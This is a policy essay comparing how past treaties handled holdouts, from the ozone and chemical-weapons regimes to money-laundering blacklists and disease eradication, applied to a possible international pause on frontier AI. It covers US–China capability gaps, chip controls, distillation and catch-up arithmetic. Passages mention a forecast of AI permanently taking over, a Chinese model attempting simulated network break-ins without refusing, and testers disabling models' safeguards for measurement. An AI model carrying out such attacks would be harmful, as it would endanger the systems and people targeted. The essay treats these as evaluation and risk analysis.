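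Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs are general purpose. A very large data center is hard to hide, as a battleship was, because it takes months to build and needs a power supply that satellites and utilities can see. An outsider can hide the training itself much more easily because, as with interwar aviation, the same equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses, and chips that serve customers one day can train a forbidden system the next. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a member can prove what it is training only by opening up facilities that also hold its commercial and military secrets.

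Coe and Vaynman mention one way around this that the interwar powers never tried. Governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that spies wouldn't have to tell them apart, but people would have had to give up civilian cars and trucks. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) treats this as a general dilemma for technologies with both civilian and military uses, since states want to limit the weapon without losing the valuable product. The equivalent for AI is a cap on the total number of advanced chips, which members could check more easily than a limit on training. However, members would lose more in medicine, research and business than navies lost under a cap on battleships, and the holdout would keep all of those benefits.

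## Treaties that put pressure on outsiders

Members of the arms control treaties mostly watched outside states and kept some way to respond. Members of other agreements have tried to change what outsiders did, either by withholding something the outsiders needed or by paying them to act.

| Agreement | How efforts combine | What members controlled | How fast outsiders moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Summation | Markets, substitutes, money | China and India joined within five years, every UN member within 22 |
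| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Weighted sum | Trade in listed chemicals | 87 members in 1997, about 180 ten years later, four states still outside |
| Financial Action Task Force lists (2010) | Weaker link | Access to international banking | Nearly all listed states passed the required laws within five years, but Iran and North Korea still fall short |
| Smallpox eradication (from 1967) | Weakest link | Vaccine, money, trained staff | Ten years to the last natural case |
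| Polio eradication (from 1988) | Weakest link | Vaccine, money, trained staff | Unfinished after 38 years |

### A trade ban to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Protecting the ozone layer is a summation problem, like cutting greenhouse gases. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that twenty-four countries negotiated the treaty in 1987, that every UN member later ratified it, and that rich countries had phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

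The Montreal Protocol took effect once 11 countries that used at least two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell to them. The import ban also extended to finished goods. According to Duncan Brack, who studied the trade rules, members had three years to list products containing CFCs, and those that did not object to the list then had a year to stop importing these products from non-members. A country that exported refrigerators therefore had a reason to join even if it made no CFCs.

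The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* records that in 1993 the members also concluded that it was not feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell by looking at a clean circuit board whether CFCs were used to clean it.

A non-member could escape the restrictions by submitting data that showed it was following the phase-out schedule. This mattered for Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties but kept to the schedule.

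According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to bring countries into the treaty or to stop factories from moving to countries outside it. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) treats both as reasons for such rules. If the purpose was to stop factories from moving, the ban could succeed even if no outsider joined.

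### What brought the outsiders in

Countries had reasons to join besides the trade ban. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the ozone problem was unusually easy. People understood the danger of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, and substitutes for CFCs were available. Most countries expected a net benefit, and some influential ones were willing to act alone. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, by Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), credits the treaty's equity, flexibility and accountability. *An International Climate Success Story*, by the Climate Leadership Council, an advocacy group, credits the combination of financial aid, technical help and the trade ban.

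The aid came from a fund that members created in 1990 to cover poorer countries' extra costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined, chiefly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. The fund and the trade ban arrived at almost the same time, so the dates can't show which one persuaded China and India to join.

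There is some direct evidence that the trade ban worked. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite a study by Wagner, who found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. Under ordinary free riding, early ratifications would if anything have made other countries less eager to ratify.

The rival explanations may also be parts of a single explanation. In the earlier example of ten states that tie trade to membership, joining has a net cost of 1.5 before trade. Suppose a substitute reduces that cost by 0.8 and a fund pays each joiner 0.6.

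| Measures in place | Net cost of joining, before trade | Other states that must already be in |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ban | 1.5 | 7 |
| Trade ban and substitute | 0.7 | 6 |
| Trade ban, substitute and fund | 0.1 | 5 |
| Substitute and fund, no trade ban | 0.1 | No number is enough |

With all three measures, a state wants to join once five others have. If five of the ten states would act whatever the others did, like the industrial countries in Barrett's account, their membership is enough to make each of the other five want to join. Removing the trade ban would leave the treaty at five members, and so would removing the substitute and the fund, so it makes little sense to credit any one measure with bringing in the other five.

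Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests that the clause requiring enough early members mattered too. Groups of volunteers voted on whether to make trade depend on contributing to a public good. Groups that needed as many votes as the tipping point to create this link tried it less often than groups that needed only one vote, but they were more likely to get everyone to contribute and earned more overall. In the paper's theory, linking trade to a public good is also more likely to fail if outsiders can retaliate with trade restrictions. The first outsiders to the Montreal Protocol were in no position to do that, since the early members included the largest markets.

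Members kept tightening the treaty through amendments that each country had to ratify separately. In *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found that countries which opened up to trade ratified these amendments faster. AI rules would need frequent updates too, so a state could join the original agreement but stay out of its latest version.

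### Chemicals that only members may buy

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and restricts trade in chemicals that could be used to make them. It sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A stockpile threatens neighboring states more than distant ones, so the danger to a state is roughly the sum of other states' stockpiles, with nearer ones counting more.

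| Schedule | Ordinary commercial use | Rule for non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1, such as sarin | Little or none | No sales |
| 2 | Some | No trade after April 28, 2000 |
| 3, such as phosgene | Large | Sales allowed with a certificate stating the use |

The WTO's account of the rules explains that Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no peaceful use, and the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* give the rules for the other two schedules. The ban on trade with outsiders is strictest for the chemicals their ordinary industry needs least, and the chemicals that industry buys in bulk remain on sale. This protected members' own exporters, but it also gave up most of the members' leverage over outsiders.

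Even so, the prospect of exclusion may have influenced the United States. American chemical companies did not want to lose export sales and lobbied for ratification, and the country ratified on April 25, 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. Most other members had never wanted chemical weapons, so the growth in membership overstates the treaty's influence, as it does for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Syria, which did want them, stayed outside for 16 years despite the trade limits. It joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes. International investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons again.

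The trade limits depend on national laws, which many members lack. OPCW (2021), a report from the organization that administers the convention, found that by July 2020 only 62% of members had passed all the initial legislation it asks for, and about 65% had full rules for reporting transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. A company in a country without these laws may be able to sell to an outsider without breaking any law at home.

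### Blacklists that work through banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has changed the laws of many countries that had no part in writing its rules. The large industrial democracies founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about 40 members. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but regional bodies have promised to follow them, and FATF (2026) describes a global network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers. Money laundering is a weaker-link problem because criminals look for the country with the laxest controls, but banks elsewhere can still question money that comes from that country.

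The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) published its first blacklist, of 16 countries and territories, in 2000. It added eight more the next year and had removed them all by 2006. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) reports that some of them complied, some complied partly and some did not comply. Since 2010 the task force has used a grey list for countries that have promised to fix their shortcomings and a blacklist for the worst cases.

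Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the lists get their power from how banks use them. Regulators can fine banks for failing to check risky customers, so banks use the lists to decide who is risky. They then delay payments to listed countries, charge more for them or stop doing business there. This hurts local banks, which press their government to pass the laws needed to get the country off the list.

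Morse estimated the effect in a 2023 talk. About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them about six years later. Nearly all the countries the task force listed had such a law within 60 months, compared with about 25% of the others, even though the listed countries started further behind, with no strong laws in 2009. Countries that depended most on international banking moved fastest.

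Those figures show that listed governments acted, but they don't show that financial losses were the reason. The task force also gave them detailed instructions and kept checking their progress. Morse's statistical model linked a listing to a fall of about 14% in what a country's banks owed to foreigners, which is a sign of money leaving. Because of missing data, the model covered only 10 of the 47 listed countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47, the effect was no longer significant. They also found no significant effect on foreign investment in stocks and bonds. Their test with all 47 countries left out Morse's control variables, so it can't rule out harm to particular countries. It does suggest that many governments acted because they feared losses that usually didn't happen.

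Some small countries lost heavily. Suppose a bank earns $200,000 a year from a small country's payments but faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 billion fine for missing a criminal transfer. The expected fine is $1 million a year, so the bank leaves. The bank would stay in a large country that brings in $50 million a year even if the risk were ten times as high, because the expected fine would be only $10 million. Morse says that Nauru and Vanuatu each went for a time without any international bank willing to serve them, and that the task force had not foreseen such withdrawals and could not easily reverse them. By the same arithmetic, this kind of pressure would be weakest on a large AI power.

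The lists also make it easier to pressure allies. In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, Zerden (2022) notes that at least 18 American allies have been on the grey list, and that a joint list spares the United States the political damage of acting alone. Countries regularly leave the list. On October 30, 2026, the task force removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

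On the same day, FATF kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on its blacklist. Iran agreed to an action plan in 2016, and since February 2020 FATF has asked all countries to restrict Iran's financial dealings. FATF's June 2026 statement listed five reports from Iran in 2024 and 2025, none of which showed a material change. By October, Iran had made limited progress on requests to freeze assets, according to Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns*. The article also cites a Reuters investigation that found at least $2 billion of military equipment had entered Iran since January 2025. In 97% of the transactions Reuters reviewed, the parties settled without transferring currency.

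Iran would gain little by complying with the Financial Action Task Force. It has learned to trade without the banks that respond to the task force's lists, and American sanctions would remain even if the task force removed it from the list. A penalty gives a holdout a reason to join only if joining would end the penalty. If members restrict chip sales to a rival for military reasons and would keep doing so after it signed an AI agreement, those restrictions won't encourage it to sign.

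### Working in the countries least able to act

Smallpox eradication was a pure weakest-link problem, as polio eradication still is. A 1960 conference called on all affected countries to coordinate their campaigns. Some acted, but according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, Brazil, which had the most cases in the Americas, and many African countries did not start vaccination programs. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) got dedicated funds for smallpox, which let it persuade countries to expand their programs, even with small sums. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

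Outsiders to the smallpox campaign needed money and skills rather than penalties. The WHO sent staff to work with national health services. Those services had less to do once a forked needle cut the vaccine needed to about a quarter of the usual dose, and health workers learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of whole populations. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the campaign during the Cold War, and *Rethinking malaria* credits their support for part of its success.

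Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the costs. Rich countries gained so much from no longer having to vaccinate that, in theory, they should readily have paid for the work in poorer ones. But the money was hard to raise, which Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes to free riding, since each donor expected others to pay. Eradication was a weakest-link problem because it had to succeed in every country, but funding depended on the donors' combined contributions, and each donor could benefit without contributing. An AI agreement that offered to pay for a poorer or careless developer's safety work could have the same trouble raising money.

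Polio has been much harder to eradicate than smallpox. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, whereas smallpox caused a distinctive rash, so polio can spread for months before anyone notices. Governments started the polio campaign in 1988 and planned to finish in 12 years. By the end of its third decade, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*, missed deadlines and extra costs were discouraging donors from supporting a similar campaign against measles.

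*Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* reports that in the mid-2000s many people doubted that India could stop polio, while computer models showed that it could with enough vaccination. India had its last case of wild polio in 2011. Wild polio has persisted longest in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where armed groups have blocked vaccinators. After the CIA used a fake vaccination drive to look for Osama bin Laden, militant commanders in Pakistan banned vaccination in areas they controlled. Money and vaccine don't help much if the people in control see health workers as spies, as Saddam Hussein saw weapons inspectors.

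### Which of these pressures AI members could apply

An AI agreement would have one strong advantage in putting pressure on outsiders, because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. American firms design most of them, one Taiwanese company makes most of them, and one Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An embargo is itself a weakest-link problem, since a holdout needs only one willing seller. If each seller has an independent 5% chance of breaking the embargo, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three sellers and 92% with fifty. Chips pass through many distributors after they leave the factory, so the number of possible leaks is well above three. An exemption like the Montreal Protocol's for non-members that follow the rules would also be useful, because Taiwan probably couldn't sign a UN treaty on AI.

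This advantage depends on who stays out. If China is the holdout and the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan cooperate, members control chip technology that China wants. If the United States is the holdout, it can use its chip designs to put pressure on the members. Chips also last for years, so a holdout that can't buy new ones can keep using the old ones, whereas losing access to foreign banks can stop a country's payments within days.

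AI does not yet have an equivalent of the CFC substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but a developer that gives up its most capable system loses what that system could have done. A safer way to build equally capable systems would be such a substitute. Outsiders that kept making CFCs could expect little more than sales in a shrinking market, whereas an AI holdout may expect military or economic dominance.

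Members could keep out a holdout's AI products by blocking its chatbots or refusing to license its models, much as the Montreal Protocol kept out products containing CFCs. But buyers often can't tell whether software, drug designs or engineering plans were made with AI, just as they couldn't tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs. The holdout would therefore keep much of the commercial benefit of its AI even if members banned every AI product it sold.

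The methods that worked best suit holdouts that are weak or dependent. A country that hosts data centers for foreign companies may respond to a blacklist if banks and cloud providers take it seriously. A developer that can't afford good security may accept help, as countries without health services did. Neither method would do much against a large state that has its own chips and strongly wants to win. Such a state is closer to Iran's position but has far more resources.

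Speed may be the greater difficulty. China took four years to join the Montreal Protocol, listed countries took up to five to change their laws, and the campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten. A holdout eight months behind, as in the first section's example, could catch up long before any of these methods worked. Members could gain time by announcing penalties in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave outsiders three years' notice of its ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol set the dates of its trade bans before they began. India joined about six months before members had to stop selling it CFCs.

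## Measurements of how far AI holdouts lag and how fast they catch up

The earlier examples put the holdout eight months behind the members, which keeps the arithmetic easy and is fairly realistic. The United States builds the most capable AI systems, and China, the only other country close to it, is four to eight months behind by most measurements.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far Chinese models lag American ones with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of what models can do. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145. The best American models were last at that level in April, just before OpenAI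 released o3, which scored about 147, so China was eight months behind.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is a rough measure of how far Chinese models lag, because nearly all the leading ones are open-weight. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found a longer lag of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in May. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used questions that developers had not seen, which makes it harder for a model to score well by training on the test.

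In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) made a stronger claim, describing the American lead as "all but erased", partly because K3 beat the top American models in a ranking of front-end coding.

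*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, lists K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch AI's index. The length of that gap in months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes five points about four months. But in 2026 a four-month lag has corresponded to about eight points, which implies a pace of 24 points a year and a gap of two and a half months.

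The gap looks wider on dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government tests on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never took full control of the target, and the best American models did so 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. They call the results preliminary, but this gap should matter more than the one in front-end coding for an agreement meant to prevent catastrophes.

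All of these figures compare released models, so if a developer keeps its best system to itself for some months, its real lead is longer than the measured one.

### Who has the chips

China's lag in computing power is much larger than its lag in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the American share at roughly 75%. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, the sevenfold gap between the United States and China equals about 20 months of growth.

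If the gap depended on compute alone, China would be 20 months behind instead of four to eight. The comparison is crude, because American companies use a lot of their chips to serve customers and Chinese developers may use a larger share for research. It still suggests that something other than chips is helping China keep up.

Chinese manufacturers can't close the compute gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory chips that it stockpiled or smuggled in. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, Epoch thinks its output would reach only about 11%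 of Nvidia's.

A chip embargo on China would need the United States, Taiwan (home of the chipmaker TSMC) and the Netherlands (home of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines). It would also need South Korea, because Huawei's best chip of 2025 used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Members can reduce their own lead by selling chips to holdouts. IFP argues that each sale of an H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China takes more computing power from the United States than it gives China, because Nvidia could have used the same factory capacity to make better chips for American customers. China has enough electricity to run the chips it gets. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), testimony by Anthropic's head of national security, notes that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added.

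Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A small developer that refused to join an agreement would probably be renting compute from one of them, so an agreement that included these companies could constrain some developers that stayed outside it.

### What followers take from the frontier

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. Some of it is homegrown and comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The rest derives from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, training environments bought from American firms, and help from American models. They think the channel that most deserves attention is *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on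 the outputs of a stronger one.

Anthropic says that four Chinese companies did this on an industrial scale. SCSP's summary of its disclosures gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million of them to operators linked to Alibaba, over about six weeks in the spring of 2026. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the Chinese company MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day. These numbers come from Anthropic, the company that was copied, and nobody outside it has checked them.

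AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the outputs of US models to make up for China's shortage of chips.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole system at once. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the Plan A proposal, thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. Published algorithms spread without wrongdoing, and in both directions between the United States and China. mtslive notes in *America First* that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques now central to American models.

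Nobody knows how much each channel contributes. SCSP warns that the narrowing gap doesn't show that distillation caused it, since benchmarks can't separate a company's own engineering from what it copied. Mtslive suggests measuring the share of each foreign release that depends on public American models. For a partial agreement, that share matters more than the size of the gap, because it determines what a holdout can do once there is nothing new to copy.

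### Catch-up time with and without copying

Suppose a holdout is six months behind and keeps pace with the frontier. A fraction *f* of its progress comes from copying the members and the rest from its own research. The members halt. As the gap shrinks there is less left to copy, so assume that copying slows in proportion to the gap while the holdout's own research continues at the same speed. If G is the gap in months, the time to catch up is

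−G × ln(1 − *f*) / *f*

If the members also cut off all copying on the day they halt, the holdout has only its own research and catches up in G / (1 − *f*).

| Share of progress from copying | Months to catch up if copying continues | Months if members cut off copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 8 | 12 |
| 80% | 12 | 30 |
| 90% | 15 | 60 |

The pause lasts as long as the lead if there is no spillover, and twice as long if 80% of the holdout's progress comes from copying. This agrees with Gan's model, in which copying supplied 81% of the follower's progress and catching up took 12 months.

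The last column is an upper limit because members can't take back published algorithms or data the holdout has already collected, and a holdout that could no longer copy would presumably put more effort into its own research. But the difference between 12 and 30 months is large enough that better security at members' laboratories and tighter checks on who uses their models might delay the holdout's catching up by more than a bigger lead would.

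The members can pause for the full 12 months only if they are willing to lose their lead over the holdout. In the 80% case, the holdout closes about half of the gap in the first four months, when there is most to copy. Members who want to keep a two-month lead have to end the pause after less than six months.

If the members slow to half speed instead of halting, the holdout in the 80% case closes the gap to about 2.3 months of full-speed progress and stays there, because its own research and what it can still copy add up to exactly half speed. It can overtake them only if they drop below a fifth of full speed. If only half of the holdout's progress came from copying, members at half speed would eventually lose their whole lead. Mtslive suggests, without the arithmetic, that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow everyone even with no treaty,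 and fairly calls this speculation.

### A year bought alone, or decades together

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. It gives the same reason as above, that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. By the formula in the previous example, a catch-up time of one year implies a copied share of about 58% if the lead is eight months, 80% if it is six and 94% if it is four. If the lead is four months and the copied share is below 94%, the formula gives a catch-up time of less than a year.

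From this the group concludes that one country pacing alone can gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. If the agreement included China, there would be no fast follower outside it to limit how long members could keep pacing. Such an agreement would take longer to negotiate, and the members' chips would keep accumulating. The group calls these chips dry tinder because they could all go into a very fast race if the agreement collapsed.

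The group also gives an example of what a year is worth. It assumes that getting from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of AI permanently taking over. If outside assessors held each company to a risk limit while the United States stayed ahead of China, the chance might fall to around 40%. With three leading companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month.

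Those figures don't show how much the assessors would have to achieve. If three companies each carry a 1% risk a month, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months, which is no longer than the full-speed race. If the slowdown stretched 18 months to 30, each company would have to stay under 0.6% a month to keep the total to 40%. The combined monthly risk would have to fall from about 7% at full speed to less than 2%. Spreading the same dangerous steps over more months wouldn't lower it that far, so most of the benefit has to come from what people do with the extra time.

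The example also assumes that the assessors are competent and can resist pressure from the companies, and that the government uses the time wisely, notices when China is about to pull ahead, and then speeds up again. The group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is and how fast AI would improve, and that it chose concrete numbers only for illustration. It also concedes that a country pacing alone doesn't control what trailing developers build, which makes it hard to say what level of risk is achievable.

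The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. The group would prefer the extra months to come late, when AI systems are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. A fixed limit on research compute provides most of those months early. Gan's model suggests a drawback to waiting, since a follower that catches up late does so when both sides' systems are very capable.

### Keeping the lead or spending it

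Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States should widen its lead over China. The company thinks tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects China to be more willing to discuss safety when the American lead is large, and it warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper precautions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, since it competes with the Chinese companies whose access it wants to restrict.

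The warning about a close race is the best objection to a one-country halt. A full halt ends with the two sides level, and in several of the race models that is when the danger is greatest. If the United States then resumed, it would have no lead that let it slow down for safety, and what it had learned during the pause would have to make up for that. The objection is weaker against a slowdown that keeps part of the lead.

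The two positions are also closer than they sound, because the measures Anthropic recommends would extend the lead and so make a longer pause possible. If the lead were 18 months and copying had stopped, the members could halt for 18 months before a holdout caught up. The remaining dispute is whether they would ever choose to halt. People who fear Chinese dominance more than loss of control will probably keep finding reasons to preserve the lead instead.

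The AI Futures Project also replies that racing may not preserve the American lead. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, faster American progress speeds up Chinese progress too. Holding capabilities steady while companies improve their security could then leave the United States further ahead when both sides reach superhuman systems. This holds only if security improves quickly, and a company may not hurry to improve it once it stops worrying about a rival.

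Those who think Kimi K3 has nearly closed the gap make a simpler objection, that little of the lead is left to use up. If the gap is two months and the copied share is 80%, a full halt would last four months.

### What shortens the time

Faster research is the biggest threat to these estimates. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If a holdout's research and copying sped up by the same factor, all the times in the table would halve, and the year would become six months.

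A holdout may not get the whole boost from AI systems that do research, because they run on chips and a country with a tenth of the world's compute can't run nearly as many of them. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute therefore turns into an advantage in algorithms. But a holdout can use American models for its research as long as they are on sale, and a pause wouldn't necessarily take them off the market. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause, companies would use all their compute to serve customers.

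Another of its proposals would let American companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If Chinese models are four to eight months behind, Chinese researchers would have somewhat better AI assistants than American researchers would. The American advantage in chips might outweigh this, but the rule would narrow the American lead faster than a general slowdown of the same size.

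Data centers can be built quickly. The notice period in the arms control section is based on a record of four months, and Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt data center. A holdout that started building when the members paused could therefore finish before it had caught up by other means, but it would also need chips. Huawei's largest known site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American data center and the world's largest. All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would fill about three quarters of one Colossus 2, so chips limit China more than construction does.

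Smuggling weakens chip export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two other published estimates agree fairly well with Epoch's, but this is weak support because Epoch's method and the second estimate's method are both partly based on the first estimate.

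Customs records give an independent sign that the trade is large. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Members of an agreement would care more about the width of the range than its middle. The range spans 1.3 million H100s, more than Colossus 2 contains. Inspectors who counted every chip in China's declared data centers could still be wrong by that much about the chips outside them, which the AI Futures Project calls dark compute. Epoch's figures also leave out chips that Chinese customers rent, mostly legally, in other countries. Members would find this rented compute easier to cut off, since the owners are often companies in countries that could join.

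Open-weight models help others catch up faster, because a government or company with no AI program of its own can download a model that trails the frontier by about four months and start from there. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Within weeks, Kimi K3 overtook it on the government testers' hacking tests. K3 attempted the attacks in those tests without refusing, and completed the whole simulated break-in in one of ten tries. A pause that began tomorrow would leave both models available, but it would stop American models from raising the level that the next open release can copy.

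Falling costs widen access further. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. If that continued through a one-year pause, a country with a tenth of the members' compute could, by the end, run more copies of a system as capable as the members' best than the members could at the start. The decline would probably slow, because some of it comes from research at the companies that would be pausing. It wouldn't stop, because a holdout that had caught up in capability would still have good reason to make its systems cheaper to run.

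## AI agreements and draft treaties, and how they treat outsiders

If a holdout could catch up within a year, members would have little time to decide how to respond, so an agreement needs terms for outsiders from the start. Most AI commitments so far have none. They support preparing for a slowdown or set out voluntary principles, and a company that ignores them loses little. Researchers have drafted fuller treaties, some of which would take much stronger measures against outsiders than the ozone or climate agreements did.

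### What companies and governments have promised

Anthropic was the first leading developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. It did so in *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 report on how far AI already speeds up the company's own research. The company wrote that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian.

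Anthropic's statement follows the reasoning of a player in an assurance game, but it commits the company to very little. Anthropic stated an expectation, not a promise, and the means of verification don't exist yet. It would also be released if a single developer near the frontier refused to slow down. If "near" includes developers eight months behind, the leading Chinese companies count. If a slowdown needs five companies and each is independently 80% likely to slow down verifiably, the chance that all five do so is about a third. Goldstein, who doubts that the race can slow down, calls the plan an extremely complex kind of arms control.

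OpenAI followed within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, employees of several companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They didn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

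*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter and gives an early count of signatures. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Hardly anyone had signed from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

The US government has already held back American models without any agreement. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. Nolan says these decisions were made with few rules and little transparency. They show that the government can stop a release, which is easier than stopping a company from training a system or using it internally.

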